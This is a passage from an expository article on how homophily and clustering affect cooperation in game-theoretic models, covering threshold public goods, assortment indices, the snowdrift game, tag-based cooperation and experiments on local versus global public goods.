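In Turner and colleagues' model, learners also choose between groups rather than individuals, so at h = 0 half of them learn from the minority, although it makes up only 5% of the population. The researchers say this is partly why smaller minorities do better, since a single innovator is more visible among 50 people than among 200. For a member of the majority, random mixing would correspond to h = 0.9, which gives a 5% chance of learning from the minority. Moderate homophily in this model therefore still gives the minority far more attention than its share of the population would. The results support some protection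 for a new practice, provided that outsiders are willing to pay it unusual attention.

### Could the poor save the forest alone?

A separated group can rescue a shared resource only if its own efforts are enough. The forest equation can be used to check this. The long-run cover for a constant level of effort is given below for an ambient temperature of 31.5°C, the temperature under full forest cover in the run where the forest died.

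| Share of the population that mitigates | Forest cover |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 79% |
| All the poor and none of the rich (75%) | 74% |
| A quarter of the population | 46% |
| Nobody | 0% |

About a fifth of the population has to mitigate for the forest to survive, and beyond that each additional mitigator helps less. These conditions favour a group acting alone. The poor could save the forest with little more than a quarter of their members, a far smaller share than an all-poor group needed in the collective-risk models.

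These figures do not match the reported results well. If all the poor mitigated, separation would reduce the forest by about 5 percentage points at this temperature. Wisniewski and colleagues report a drop from about 80% to about 50% across most temperatures in the first case, but they also state that practically all the poor mitigated. In the second case, the 45% they report is close to what the equation gives when only a quarter of the population mitigates.

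The published payoffs make the second case harder to explain. Wisniewski and colleagues describe the rich as having less to lose from climate change, but their equations use the same f for both classes. Under the standard settings, mitigation also costs the rich half as much as the poor, and dissatisfaction lowers only the poor's payoffs. If both classes start with half their members mitigating and have no contact, the poor always have less reason to mitigate than the rich and should never end up mitigating more.

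Homophily also does not reduce the dissatisfaction of the poor, who still resent the rich even when they ignore them in every other respect. In this run, if all the rich stopped mitigating and the income gap stayed the same, dissatisfaction would add about 4 to the cost of mitigating for the poor. Approval from their own class is worth at most 1, and f would add only about 0.05 once the forest was steady, so the poor would stop mitigating.

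The simulations may use settings that the paper does not list, or the two classes may have been switched, since the rich class is exactly a quarter of the population. Either way, the 45% figure is weak evidence that an echo chamber of poor people can save the forest. The more general argument still holds for any class that has an established habit of mitigating and norms strong enough to sustain it, but with these payoffs the rich seem more likely than the poor to be that class.

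Wisniewski and colleagues say their conclusion depends on poor countries having the resources to act. The simulations cannot test this condition, because mitigating lowers a person's payoff but nobody ever runs out of money. If the poor needed money from the rich to mitigate, for instance from a redistributed carbon tax, they would depend on cooperation with the class that separation is supposed to protect them from. If they managed alone, they would pay the whole cost of a forest that also benefits the rich.

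Nobody has fitted the social side of these models closely enough to say which case is more realistic. Bury and colleagues call their social parameters "more speculative" than the climate ones and give them wide ranges. When Wisniewski and colleagues varied several parameters in further simulations, homophily often widened the conditions under which some forest survived. In one set, the forest survived without homophily only if the perceived cost of warming had a maximum above 6 and rose gradually with temperature, while full homophily removed most of these restrictions. These results show that the effect isn't confined to a single setting, but not how often real societies are in the conditions where it occurs.

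*Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) used geophysical, economic and survey data to set a model's parameters for five world regions. Norms amplified whatever attitude a region already had towards mitigation, and mitigation in one region could lead others either to follow or to do less. The second possibility is a problem for the case for separation, because a group that ignores another's opinions can still benefit from its actions and do less as a result.

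## Does it matter how the benefit grows with the number of contributors?

In the linear game, moving a cooperator from one group to another doesn't change the total benefit. But when a group has to reach a target, or when each further contribution helps less than the last, the total depends a good deal on how cooperators are spread across groups, so clustering can raise or lower it.

### Groups of six that need three contributors

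Suppose that groups of six reach their target if at least three members contribute, and that for now nobody changes their behaviour. If 30% of people cooperate and groups form at random, about 26% of groups contain three or more cooperators and succeed. If cooperators form groups only with one another, 30% of groups consist entirely of cooperators and succeed, while the rest fail, so sorting helps slightly. If 50% of people cooperate, about 66% of random groups succeed but only 50% of sorted ones, so sorting does harm. The two arrangements do equally well when about 35% of people cooperate.

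Sorting puts cooperators in the same groups. This helps when cooperators are scarce, because some groups then have enough of them to succeed. When cooperators are plentiful, sorting wastes them, because each successful group has six contributors but needs only three.

The crossing point depends heavily on the target because the target changes how often random groups succeed. With perfect sorting, the success rates are 30% and 50% whatever the target is.

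| Contributors needed out of six | Random groups that succeed if 30% cooperate | Random groups that succeed if 50% cooperate | Random groups do better when cooperators exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 0% |
| 2 | 58% | 89% | 8% |
| 3 | 26% | 66% | 35% |
| 4 | 7% | 34% | 65% |
| 5 | 1% | 11% | 92% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2% | Never |

So clustering is most useful for demanding targets that few people are willing to work towards. An organiser who could assign people to groups would do better than either arrangement by putting exactly three cooperators into as many groups as possible. With 30% cooperators, 60% of groups would then succeed, and with 50%, all of them would. When every group has three cooperators, a cooperator has two cooperators among its five companions and a defector has three, so the index of assortativity is −0.2. *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*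 (van Veelen, 2009) shows that the index cannot go lower than this in groups of six.

### Letting behaviour change

The comparison changes once people respond to what they earn. Suppose each person starts with 1, a contribution costs 0.1, and a group that misses its target has a 50% risk of losing everything. In a sorted population, cooperators keep 0.9 and defectors keep 0.5 on average, so cooperation spreads until every group succeeds. In random groups, contributing raises a person's expected earnings only if it has more than a 20% chance of deciding whether the group meets its target. A population that starts half cooperative settles at about 63% cooperators, and about 86% of its groups succeed.

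Sorting therefore starts out worse (50% against 66%) but ends up better. This assumes that people join groups of cooperators as soon as they switch to cooperating, which is a strong assumption for any real society.

*Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) studies less extreme sorting, in which groups form partly among relatives. Its main example is a prehistoric hunt by a group of eight, in which at least five must take part to kill the animal. All eight share the meat, which is worth 3 to each, and each hunter loses 1 whether or not the hunt succeeds. A hunter therefore ends up with 2 if the hunt succeeds and −1 if it fails, while someone who stays behind gets 3 or 0.

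People inherit their strategy, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. The offspring of all groups compete in one large pool, so relatives, unlike neighbours on a grid, don't compete mainly with each other.

The homophily parameter h is the expected share of new recruits who are kin of an existing member. Kristensen and colleagues consider three ways in which a group could form:

- A leader recruits everyone else, choosing kin with probability h. The foraging bands of the Nambikwara people in Brazil inspired this version.
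- A randomly chosen current member recruits the next one, again choosing kin with probability h.
- Each member attracts its own kin, and the group as a whole attracts strangers with a fixed strength. Recruits are then more likely to be kin as the group grows.

In random groups, people gain by hunting only if they have more than a one-in-three chance of being decisive. With eight people and a threshold of five, that chance never exceeds about 29%, so hunting dies out however many people hunt at first.

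Raising h changes this in three steps. First, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors becomes possible. With further increases, a population of cooperators can keep defectors out, and a few cooperators can spread through a population of defectors. Which of these two happens first depends on the payoffs. For groups recruited by a leader, Kristensen and colleagues' equations imply the following thresholds.

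| Homophily (h) | Outcome when five hunters are needed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Cooperation dies out |
| 0.12 to 0.40 | Cooperators persist alongside defectors if enough of them are present at the start |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | Everyone cooperates or nobody does, depending on the start |
| Above 0.49 | Cooperation spreads from a few people to everyone |

In the second example, the hunt needs only four people, and each hunter loses 0.5 if it fails. Cooperation can now survive without homophily. In random groups, cooperators settle at about 47% of the population if they start above about 30%. But cooperation still needs homophily to get started. In groups recruited by a leader, a few cooperators can spread only when h is above about 0.30.

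### Why cooperation is harder to start than to keep

When cooperators are rare in the population, a cooperator in a random group is almost always the only one, so the hunt fails and the cooperator's contribution is wasted. Homophily solves this problem because a cooperator's relatives probably cooperate too. If cooperators recruit their relatives, some groups still reach the threshold.

Once cooperators are common, strangers can supply the other hunters that relatives supplied before. A random group will often contain just enough hunters for one more to make the hunt succeed, and a person in that position gains by hunting. In the linear game, by contrast, the assortment that cooperators need does not depend on how common they are.

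A population's history also matters, because cooperation needs a higher h to start than to last. In groups recruited by a leader, with five hunters needed, everyone comes to cooperate if h starts at 0.6. If h then falls to 0.25, about 76% still cooperate. If it falls further, to 0.1, cooperation disappears. Returning h to 0.25 does not bring it back, because at that level cooperators must make up at least about 40% of the population before their share can grow. Cooperation returns only if h rises above 0.49 or many people start cooperating at the same time.

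This suggests that the same amount of clustering can occur alongside widespread cooperation in one society and none in another. Someone comparing the two would find no effect of clustering, although it may have been essential for cooperation to begin. It also suggests that a society that has stopped cooperating might do better to get people to start again at the same time than to slightly rebuild its old communities.

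Kristensen and colleagues propose that this is how humans came to cooperate with strangers. Early humans lived mostly among kin, where cooperation could begin, and kept cooperating as their networks widened. In support, they note that the returns to hunting tend to rise steeply and then level off as hunters join. They also point out that many players in laboratory public-goods games give more when others give more. This makes sense for someone used to nonlinear games but does not pay in the linear game they are playing. Populations also contain both cooperative and uncooperative people, as the model predicts.

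The evidence fits the proposal, but it also fits other explanations. People may match others' contributions out of a sense of fairness, for example, and many other models produce mixtures of types. The model more securely establishes the logical point that homophily can be necessary for cooperation to arise without being necessary for it to continue.

The results don't depend on a sharp threshold. Kristensen and colleagues also tried S-shaped benefit curves, and the results for a steep curve closely resembled those for the threshold. With a gentler curve, cooperators could no longer survive in random groups in either example, but homophily still helped cooperation start and persist.

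Group size and the height of the threshold matter more than how the benefit grows. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a threshold of half the group, cooperators can persist in random groups of six but not of eight. To persist, they need the chance that one player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold to exceed one third, the ratio of cost to benefit. That chance peaks at 35% in groups of six and 29% in groups of eight.

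A higher threshold can make cooperation harder to start but more secure once established. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, found that when contributing is costly, well-mixed populations cooperate more at low and high thresholds than at intermediate ones. This is because the threshold affects the chance that one player's contribution is decisive. In groups of eight, that chance can reach about 40% if two or seven contributors are needed, but only 29% if four or five are. When seven are needed, however, the chance is high only if almost everyone already cooperates, so cooperation in such groups depends especially heavily on their history.

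### Why one measure of assortment is not enough

Van Veelen proves that in a linear public-goods game, the index of assortativity is all one needs to know about how groups form to predict which strategy earns more. The paper also gives two examples of how this fails in other games.

The milder failure occurs in pairs, where the index is still the right quantity to measure but the level required depends on how many people already cooperate. In van Veelen's example, two cooperators earn 2.5 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff by 1 if the partner defects, but by only 0.5 if the partner cooperates. As a result, a few cooperators can spread if the index is above 0.4, while a population of cooperators can resist defectors if it is above 0.25.

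Hamilton's rule can then give the wrong answer. In a population of cooperators, having a cooperative partner raises a player's payoff by 2.5, and cooperating lowers it by 0.5. At an index of 0.22, relatedness times benefit is 0.55, which is more than 0.5, so the rule predicts that cooperation is stable, but defectors invade. When two defectors meet, each loses only 2, not 2.5, by not having a cooperative partner, so the rule overstates how much defectors lose by meeting each other.

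In larger groups, the index itself is inadequate. Van Veelen uses a three-player stag hunt, in which each hunter earns 1 if all three hunt and −1 otherwise, and anyone who stays at home earns nothing. Eighteen people could form six groups of three in either of these two ways.

| | Groups with three hunters | Groups with two | Groups with one | Groups with none | Average payoff of a hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
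| First arrangement | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Second arrangement | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.33 |

In both arrangements, half of the people hunt. A hunter's companion is also a hunter two thirds of the time, and a non-hunter's companion is a hunter one third of the time, so the index is 1/3 in both. But hunting spreads under the first arrangement and declines under the second, because the payoff depends on complete groups of three hunters and the index is based only on pairs.

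The same is true of the eight-person hunt. If a rare cooperator always has exactly three cooperators among its seven companions, the index is 3/7 and every hunt falls one cooperator short. The index is also 3/7 if all seven companions cooperate in three-sevenths of hunts and none cooperate in the rest, but then the rare cooperator earns 0.29 on average and cooperation spreads.

Kristensen and colleagues therefore use Ohtsuki's 2014 method, which relies on the probability that any number of people drawn from a group, from two up to the whole group, descend from the same ancestor. This probability depends on how the group forms, so group formation matters even at the same h. Recruitment by a leader favours cooperation most, because the leader's family keeps a constant share of the group however large the group becomes. When any member can recruit, a stranger may bring in their own relatives,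 and the largest family's share shrinks towards zero in very large groups.

Biologists disagree about how much this damages Hamilton's approach. *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts the critics' point that the concept of inclusive fitness assumes effects that simply add up. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* replies that researchers have several ways of handling effects that don't, such as adding a term to Hamilton's rule or assuming weak selection. In van Veelen's example of pairs, weak selection restores the rule if it means that strategies differ only slightly, but not if it means shrinking all the payoffs in proportion. In the three-player stag hunt, the rule fails even when strategies differ only slightly. If the rule needs another term, then costs, benefits and relatedness are not enough by themselves. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, writes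 that a theoretical framework for nonlinear cooperation is now "taking shape".

In human groups, a survey of how often cooperators associate with one another could be enough to predict contributions to a linear public good. For a project with a minimum size, the survey would also need to include how many cooperators each group contains.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

Thresholds are only one kind of nonlinear benefit. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, uses a formula that covers a range of curves. If k people contribute, each member of the group receives

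(r/n)(1 + w + w² + … + w^(k−1)).

The first contribution is worth r/n to each player, and each further one is worth w times as much as the one before. The game is linear if w is 1. Returns diminish if w is below 1, as when yeast cells release an enzyme that produces food but each cell can eat only a limited amount. Returns increase if w is above 1, as in some chemical reactions whose rate rises more than proportionally with the amount of a substance.

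Under random mixing, the outcome depends on whether a contributor's return from its own contribution exceeds the cost of contributing, both when nobody else contributes and when everyone else does. If the return is below the cost in both cases, cooperation dies out, and if it is above the cost in both, everyone cooperates. If it exceeds the cost only when nobody else contributes, cooperators and defectors coexist. If it exceeds the cost only when everyone else contributes, the population ends up with all cooperators or all defectors.

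The effect of clustering depends on the shape of the benefit curve. The table below applies Hauert's formula to the five-player game with r = 3. It uses the same type of assortment as the linear analysis, in which a player's companions either all match the player or are a random sample. The second and third columns give the average benefit per person, before costs, with the share of contributors fixed at half the population.

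| Value of each further contribution | Benefit in random groups | Benefit in perfectly sorted groups | Index needed for cooperation to start | Index needed to keep defectors out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less than the last | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| The same | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30% more than the last | 2.02 | 2.71 | 0.08 | 0 |

With increasing returns, clustering raises the total benefit even before anyone changes their behaviour. A little clustering is enough to start cooperation, and once everyone cooperates, cooperation survives without clustering. With diminishing returns, clustering lowers the total benefit as long as behaviour stays the same. It can still make cooperation spread, but it has to be much stronger, and at intermediate levels of clustering some defectors remain.

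Diminishing returns make clustering less helpful to cooperation, but it still helps, at least in this simple model where assortment is imposed. When players are arranged on a network and copy their neighbours, diminishing returns make clustering hinder cooperation.

### The snowdrift game on a grid

The snowdrift game is an extreme case of diminishing returns. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and either can clear the road for both. Suppose a clear road is worth 3 to each driver and the shovelling costs 2, which they split if both work. If both shovel, each earns 2. If only one shovels, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 3. If neither shovels, both earn nothing. The second shoveller adds nothing to the benefit and only reduces the first one's work.

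In the snowdrift game, the best choice is to do the opposite of the other player. In a well-mixed population, this leads to a stable mix in which half the players cooperate. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that placing the players on a grid, where they play with their neighbours and copy them, often reduces the share of cooperators below this level and can eliminate them. *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* describes this finding as surprising because most researchers had believed that spatial structure generally supports cooperation.

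Earnings on a square grid, where each player has four neighbours, show what goes wrong. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 4, which is 1 from each neighbour, while each of those neighbours earns 3 and so tends to copy it. Once all four have switched, the cooperators form a cross, and the four outer ones earn 5 each. A defector just beyond the tip of an arm touches one cooperator and earns 3, so it tends to switch. But a defector in the angle between two arms touches two cooperators and earns 6, so it has no reason to switch.

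The arms grow outwards and the gaps between them stay open, so cooperators end up in thin branches with defectors on both sides. *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011) contrasts these branches with the large, compact clusters that protect cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the same paper, a grid where each player has four neighbours is the best arrangement for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the worst in the snowdrift game.

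Cooney and colleagues prove that more assortment favours cooperation in every two-player game where each player always prefers a cooperative partner. This includes the snowdrift game, so assortment by itself isn't to blame. In the example above, an imposed assortment index of 0.2 would raise the share of cooperators from 50% to 75%. On the grid, however, competition between neighbours can offset the gains from assortment, as Taylor and Day (2004) point out in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, their commentary on Hauert and Doebeli's finding.

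Later work has narrowed the result without overturning it. Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008), in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*, left some sites on the grid empty and let players move at random. This could stop space from harming cooperation in the snowdrift game, and it increased cooperation further in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, notes that space can also promote cooperation in the snowdrift game if players cooperate with some probability, instead of always or never, and update one at a time. Networks with a few highly connected hubs help cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, according to *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation* (2008).

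Hauert's 2006 paper uses the formula with w to extend the comparison from pairs to groups. Spatial structure helps cooperation when defectors would otherwise take over completely, but only over a limited range of payoffs. When cooperators and defectors would otherwise coexist, it sometimes helps cooperation but often harms it. The size of these effects depends strongly on how players update their strategies.

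*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) compares many two-player games and update rules and rejects the view that space robustly helps cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review that draws on the same programme of simulations, concludes that population structure has no general influence on cooperation, because its effect depends on the game and the update rule. The review does find a robust influence in coordination games, where the best choice is to do what others do. Public goods with a threshold somewhat resemble coordination games while cooperators are too few to reach the threshold, which is also when sorting cooperators into the same groups helps most.

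## Does it matter whether the benefit stops at the group's border?

In the threshold games above, sorting cooperators into the same groups changed how many groups succeeded, because each group had its own target and kept its own benefit. But many public goods, such as a stable climate, benefit everyone, regardless of which group contributed.

### One good for the whole population

Suppose 600 people, half of them contributors, form 100 groups of six. If each group needs three contributors, sorting lowers the success rate from 66% to 50%. If the population needs 300 contributors in total instead, it succeeds with or without sorting. Regrouping the same contributors doesn't change their number, so clustering affects a shared target only by changing what people do, as in Wisniewski and colleagues' forest model.

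A single large target also weakens the incentive to contribute. When half of the people contribute, a member of a group of six has a 31% chance of being decisive. With one target of 300 for all 600 people, the chance never exceeds about 3%, however people are grouped. If contributing costs a tenth of a person's wealth, the expected benefit to that person is then less than the cost, even when missing the target means certain ruin.

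The linear game has a similar limit. If the benefit spreads evenly over a large population, defectors collect as much from other people's contributions as cooperators do, however strong the assortment. In between, let g be the share of the benefit that stays in the group, while the rest spreads over everyone. Only the part that stays can reward cooperators for clustering, so gr replaces r in the earlier condition:

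a > (n − gr)/(gr(n − 1)).

For five players and r = 3, the required index of assortativity rises quickly as more of the benefit leaks out.

| Share of the benefit that stays in the group | Index needed for cooperation to spread |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.79 |
| A third or less | No index is high enough |

The argument that clustering protects cooperators is therefore much stronger for a shared well than for clean air.

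### Labels that mark who gets help

People can keep a benefit within a group if they can recognise its members, for example by an accent or a style of hat. Theorists call such a visible label a tag. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) simulated 100 agents, each with a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. In each generation, every agent met three others at random and helped those whose tags differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping cost 0.1 and gave the recipient 1. Each agent then compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random, and copied that agent's tag and tolerance if that agent had scored higher. Tags and tolerances also occasionally changed at random.

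On average, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters, because they copied the tag and the tolerance together, which tied the tag to a way of behaving. In a typical run, intolerant agents did well at first by accepting help from many and helping few, and the rate of helping fell from 67% to 43%. Then a small cluster of agents with similar tags prospered by helping one another and grew to about 75–80% of the population.

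The clusters did not last because random changes gradually raised tolerance within them, until a newcomer appeared whose tag lay within the others' tolerance but whose own tolerance was too narrow to include them. It received help without returning it, so it multiplied. Its copies shared its exact tag and helped one another, and the rate of helping recovered until the next such newcomer appeared. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) attributes these swings to random changes that raise agents' tolerance more often than they lower it.

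The result had limits even in the original model. With two encounters per generation instead of three, agents helped only 4.3% of the time. With three encounters, the rate stayed near 74% for costs up to 0.3 but dropped to 25% at a cost of 0.5.

A more serious problem is that tolerance could not fall below zero, so agents with identical tags always had to help each other. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) let tolerance fall just below zero, which allowed an agent to refuse everyone. The rate of helping fell to 1.48%. A defector with the popular tag received help from the whole cluster and gave none, and its copies carried the same tag, so the tag no longer indicated whether an agent would help.

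In a published reply, Riolo and colleagues reproduced the collapse but objected that the change made refusal too easy. Random changes in tolerance had a standard deviation of 0.01, so half of them would produce a defector from an agent with a tolerance of zero, and about one in six would from an agent with a tolerance of 0.01. When defectors arose less often, cooperation could return, though how much depended on the cost of helping, the number of encounters and how agents learned. Both sides accept that defectors can invade any particular tag group. Tags can still support cooperation in the population, but it is fragile because it depends on new cooperative groups forming faster than defectors ruin the old ones.

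### Ethnocentrism and in-group favouritism

From the start, Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model of ethnocentrism allowed agents to defect against others with the same tag. Agents lived on a grid, carried one of four tags, and had one rule for neighbours with their own tag and another for neighbours with a different tag. Offspring settled near their parents. By the end, about 75% of agents helped only neighbours with their own tag, 15% helped all neighbours, 8% helped none and 2% helped only neighbours with a different tag.

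Whether the tags caused the cooperation is less clear, since the grid already kept relatives together. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) ran versions with and without tags and concluded that cooperation arose because offspring stayed close to their parents. In related work, Axelrod (2005) reports that tags may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents are already biased towards similar others. In the grid model, tags may therefore affect whom cooperators exclude more than whether cooperation arises.

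Fu, Tarnita and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of in-group favoritism*, removed the grid, so everyone in their model interacts with everyone else. Each person belongs to one of several groups and has a strategy, which sets the probability of helping members of the same group and the probability of helping outsiders. People copy a successful person's group and strategy together, but sometimes end up with a random group or strategy.

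How well group membership predicts strategy depends on how often people switch groups at random. If they almost never switch, everybody ends up in the same group, where defectors exploit the helpers. If they switch constantly, membership no longer indicates how someone behaves. With ten groups, weak selection and rare changes of strategy, the model's formula gives the following requirements for selection to favour helping all insiders and no outsiders, where a generation means one act of copying per person.

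| Random switches of group per generation, in the whole population | Benefit of helping must exceed its cost by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.7 |
| 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 4.7 |

More groups make favouritism easier to sustain. At the best switching rate, the required ratio is about 7.2 with two groups and 1.24 with a hundred. If defectors ruin one group, people can leave it for others where helpers are doing better. Fu, Tarnita and colleagues predict that real people who grow up in more diverse communities will show a stronger in-group bias.

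Selection did not favour helping outsiders under any of the conditions studied. The mechanism can therefore support contributions to a good that only members enjoy, but not to one that everyone shares.

Favouritism can also arise from reputation when information stops at the group's border. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models people who play both within and across groups but share information about reputations only within their own group.

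### Would people come to prefer their own label?

The models so far mostly assume that agents can treat similar others differently. *The Evolution of Homophily* (Fu, Nowak and colleagues, 2012) examines when a preference for similar others would evolve. In its model, two individuals who meet interact only if both want to. The payoff from interacting depends on whether they have the same label, and if they don't interact, they get nothing.

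A preference for one's own label could evolve even when mixed interactions were worth more. Approaching individuals with a different label achieves little if they want to interact only with their own, and members of a large group easily find one another. In one of the paper's examples, with 50 individuals and two labels, homophily has the advantage as long as a same-label interaction is worth at least half as much as a mixed one. With four labels, a same-label interaction must be worth at least as much as a mixed one.

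Ramazi, Cao and Weissing (2016), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily*, dispute how general this is. They point out that the average preference in the earlier simulations was often only 0.51 or 0.52, where 0.5 means no preference. When they used ten labels and allowed individuals to interact either only with their own label or only with other labels, homophily reliably won only if same-label interactions were worth at least 7.5 times as much as mixed ones. When they added individuals who would interact with anyone, these generally did best. Pure homophily survived alongside them only where a single label had taken over, so it no longer excluded anybody.

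The objection is persuasive for this game, in which turning someone away always means losing a benefit. It is weaker for public goods, because a potential partner may be a defector. Avoiding outsiders can then be worthwhile, but only if members of a person's own group are more likely to cooperate. This again raises the problem of keeping group labels correlated with behaviour.

### Wealth as a sign of past conduct

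Defectors can easily adopt arbitrary labels. Wealth may be harder to fake if it comes from past behaviour, as it does for the agents in Johnson and Smirnov's simulations who seek out and cooperate with others of equal wealth.

A simplified example shows how such agents find one another. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 4, and everyone starts with nothing. Two equal-seekers in a population of defectors each meet a defector in their first game and fall to −1. The two defectors who exploited them rise to 4, and the other defectors stay at 0. Being exploited has left only the equal-seekers at −1, so if they can see each other's wealth, they pair up in the next game and gain 3 each. Their equal gains keep their wealth equal, so they keep pairing up. After five games each has 11, while their exploiters still have 4.

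This also helps explain why the strategy did better among defectors than among unconditional cooperators. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, its share grew by about 15% in a generation when 80% of the population defected and 10% cooperated unconditionally. Its share grew by only 1% when roughly 10% defected and 80% cooperated unconditionally.

The strategy rarely spread to a majority when its users could see the wealth of less than 10% of the population. When they could see between 10% and 20%, its median final share was 79%.

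Johnson and Smirnov also tested two kinds of impostor. One behaved like an equal-seeker until a randomly chosen game and defected from then on. It won a majority in 23% of runs, compared with 71% for the genuine strategy. Its first defection made it richer than its partner, so genuine equal-seekers could avoid it afterwards. The other impostor defected occasionally throughout. It often met and exploited copies of itself, and its median share never rose above 2.5%. Wealth therefore works better than an arbitrary tag because defecting changes it, though defection that starts late enough still goes unpunished.

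This doesn't contradict the models in which separating rich from poor weakens cooperation, because those models treat wealth as a fixed endowment and make both classes depend on the same group target. In Johnson and Smirnov's model, each benefit goes to one chosen partner, so defectors elsewhere get none of it. If their agents had unequal inheritances, an exploited cooperator from a rich family could be as wealthy as a successful defector from a poor one, and the strategy would probably lose much of its advantage. Inheritance, luck and talent all affect wealth in most real societies, so wealth is likely to be a much weaker cue to who cooperates than it is in the simulations.

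### Choosing between a local and a global good

People often have to decide which good to support as well as whether to contribute. Du (2018), in *Insurance optimizes complex interactive and cooperative behaviors in public goods games*, models this choice for 100 people of 20 types, with five people in each type. Each person has one unit and can do one of three things with it:

- keep it;
- give it to a local fund, which doubles it and divides it among the five people of that type;
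- give it to a global fund, which triples it and divides it among all 100.

A contributor gets back 0.4 of each unit contributed locally and 0.03 of each unit contributed globally. If the global fund falls short of 200, there is an 80% chance that a disaster wipes out everyone's earnings. Reaching 200 takes 67 contributors, who must come from at least 14 of the 20 types, so no group can avert the disaster alone.

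Without insurance, global contributions fell as people responded more strongly to differences in earnings. The effect on local contributions depended on whom people compared themselves with. Stronger imitation within a type led more people to keep their money, because those who keep their unit always finish 1 ahead of those in their type who give it away. Stronger imitation between types increased local contributions, because if no disaster strikes, members of a type earn 2 each when they all give locally, compared with 1 each when they all give nothing. People can see the value of a local good by comparing types, but not the value of the global good, since every type receives the same amount of it.

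Du then adds insurance that refunds part of a global contributor's donation if disaster strikes. Global contributions rose with the size of the refund, and they now increased when people responded more strongly to earnings. By the model's payoffs, if the target is missed, a global contributor does better than someone of the same type who keeps their money when

refund rate > (1 − risk)/risk.

The insurance works by giving contributors a private return on a public contribution. At a risk of 80%, a refund of more than a quarter is enough. But once the target is met, the insurance pays nothing, and those who kept their money are again 1 ahead.

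Du also found that higher risks and higher targets increased global contributions, and attributes this to awareness of a crisis. The payoffs suggest a less encouraging reason, which is that the population misses a higher target more often, so contributors are eligible for compensation more often. Players also pay nothing for the insurance beyond their ordinary contributions. With 60 contributors and a refund of half, the insurer should expect to pay out 24 units. Du suggests that governments, donors or an insurer's other business could supply the money, but someone would have to contribute to that fund too.

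### What people do when offered both

Experiments can offer real people the same choice. In a study published in 2009, Nancy Buchan and colleagues gave participants tokens to divide among three accounts. As the magazine Discover describes the design, players kept the tokens they put in the Personal account. The experimenters doubled tokens in the Local account and split them among four people from the same area. They tripled tokens in the World account and split them among twelve people, made up of three such groups from different countries.

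| Where a player puts one token | Return to the player | Total for the four local players | Total for all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| World | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

These returns separate three motives. A selfish player keeps everything, a player who cares only about the local group gives to the Local account, and one who cares equally about all twelve gives to the World account. People from more globalised countries, and people with more global connections of their own, gave relatively more to the World account. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, a later analysis by Buchan, Brewer and colleagues, found that identifying with the world community helped motivate cooperation. It covered the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Since nobody assigned people to be globalised or to feel like world citizens, these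 results do not establish what causes what.

People often favour the local good, but their giving also depends on the relative returns. *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2010) found that participants in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan all gave significantly more to a small-group good than to one for the whole group, though the pattern of giving differed between countries. *Leveling up?* (Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier laboratory work as showing that people favour the smaller group when both goods produce the same total benefit, but give significantly more to the larger group's good when it produces more, as in *Only for my own neighborhood?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2003).

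Gallier and colleagues tested whether real neighbourhood ties weaken this shift. They recruited 616 people from city districts in one German region to play online, in groups of four nested within groups of eight. Only some participants knew that their group of four came from their own neighbourhood. The researchers also varied the return on the regional good. People gave more to the region when the return was higher, and the increase was not significantly smaller among those who knew they were playing with neighbours.

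Neighbourhood ties had some effect. People with above-median attachment to their neighbourhood, and those the researchers had prompted to think about it, gave more locally when they knew that neighbours would benefit. Participants also continued to give something to the local good when the regional one produced more in total. But this preference for the local good did not cancel the effect of a better regional return.

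This is some reason to doubt that group loyalty necessarily reduces contributions to wider public goods, although finding no significant difference doesn't show that none exists. The setting also favoured regional contributions, because the region included each participant's neighbourhood, so these contributions still benefited the neighbours, and the two neighbourhoods were not in conflict. Gallier and colleagues caution that local loyalty could do much more harm in poor, rural or sectarian settings, especially where people see the other half of the larger group as outsiders.

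## Does it matter whether people play together or only learn together?

Echo chambers limit whom people learn from, but not necessarily whom they play with. The table below lists some models that assume each combination of limits on learning and play.

| | People learn from anyone | People learn mostly from their own cluster |
|---|---|---|
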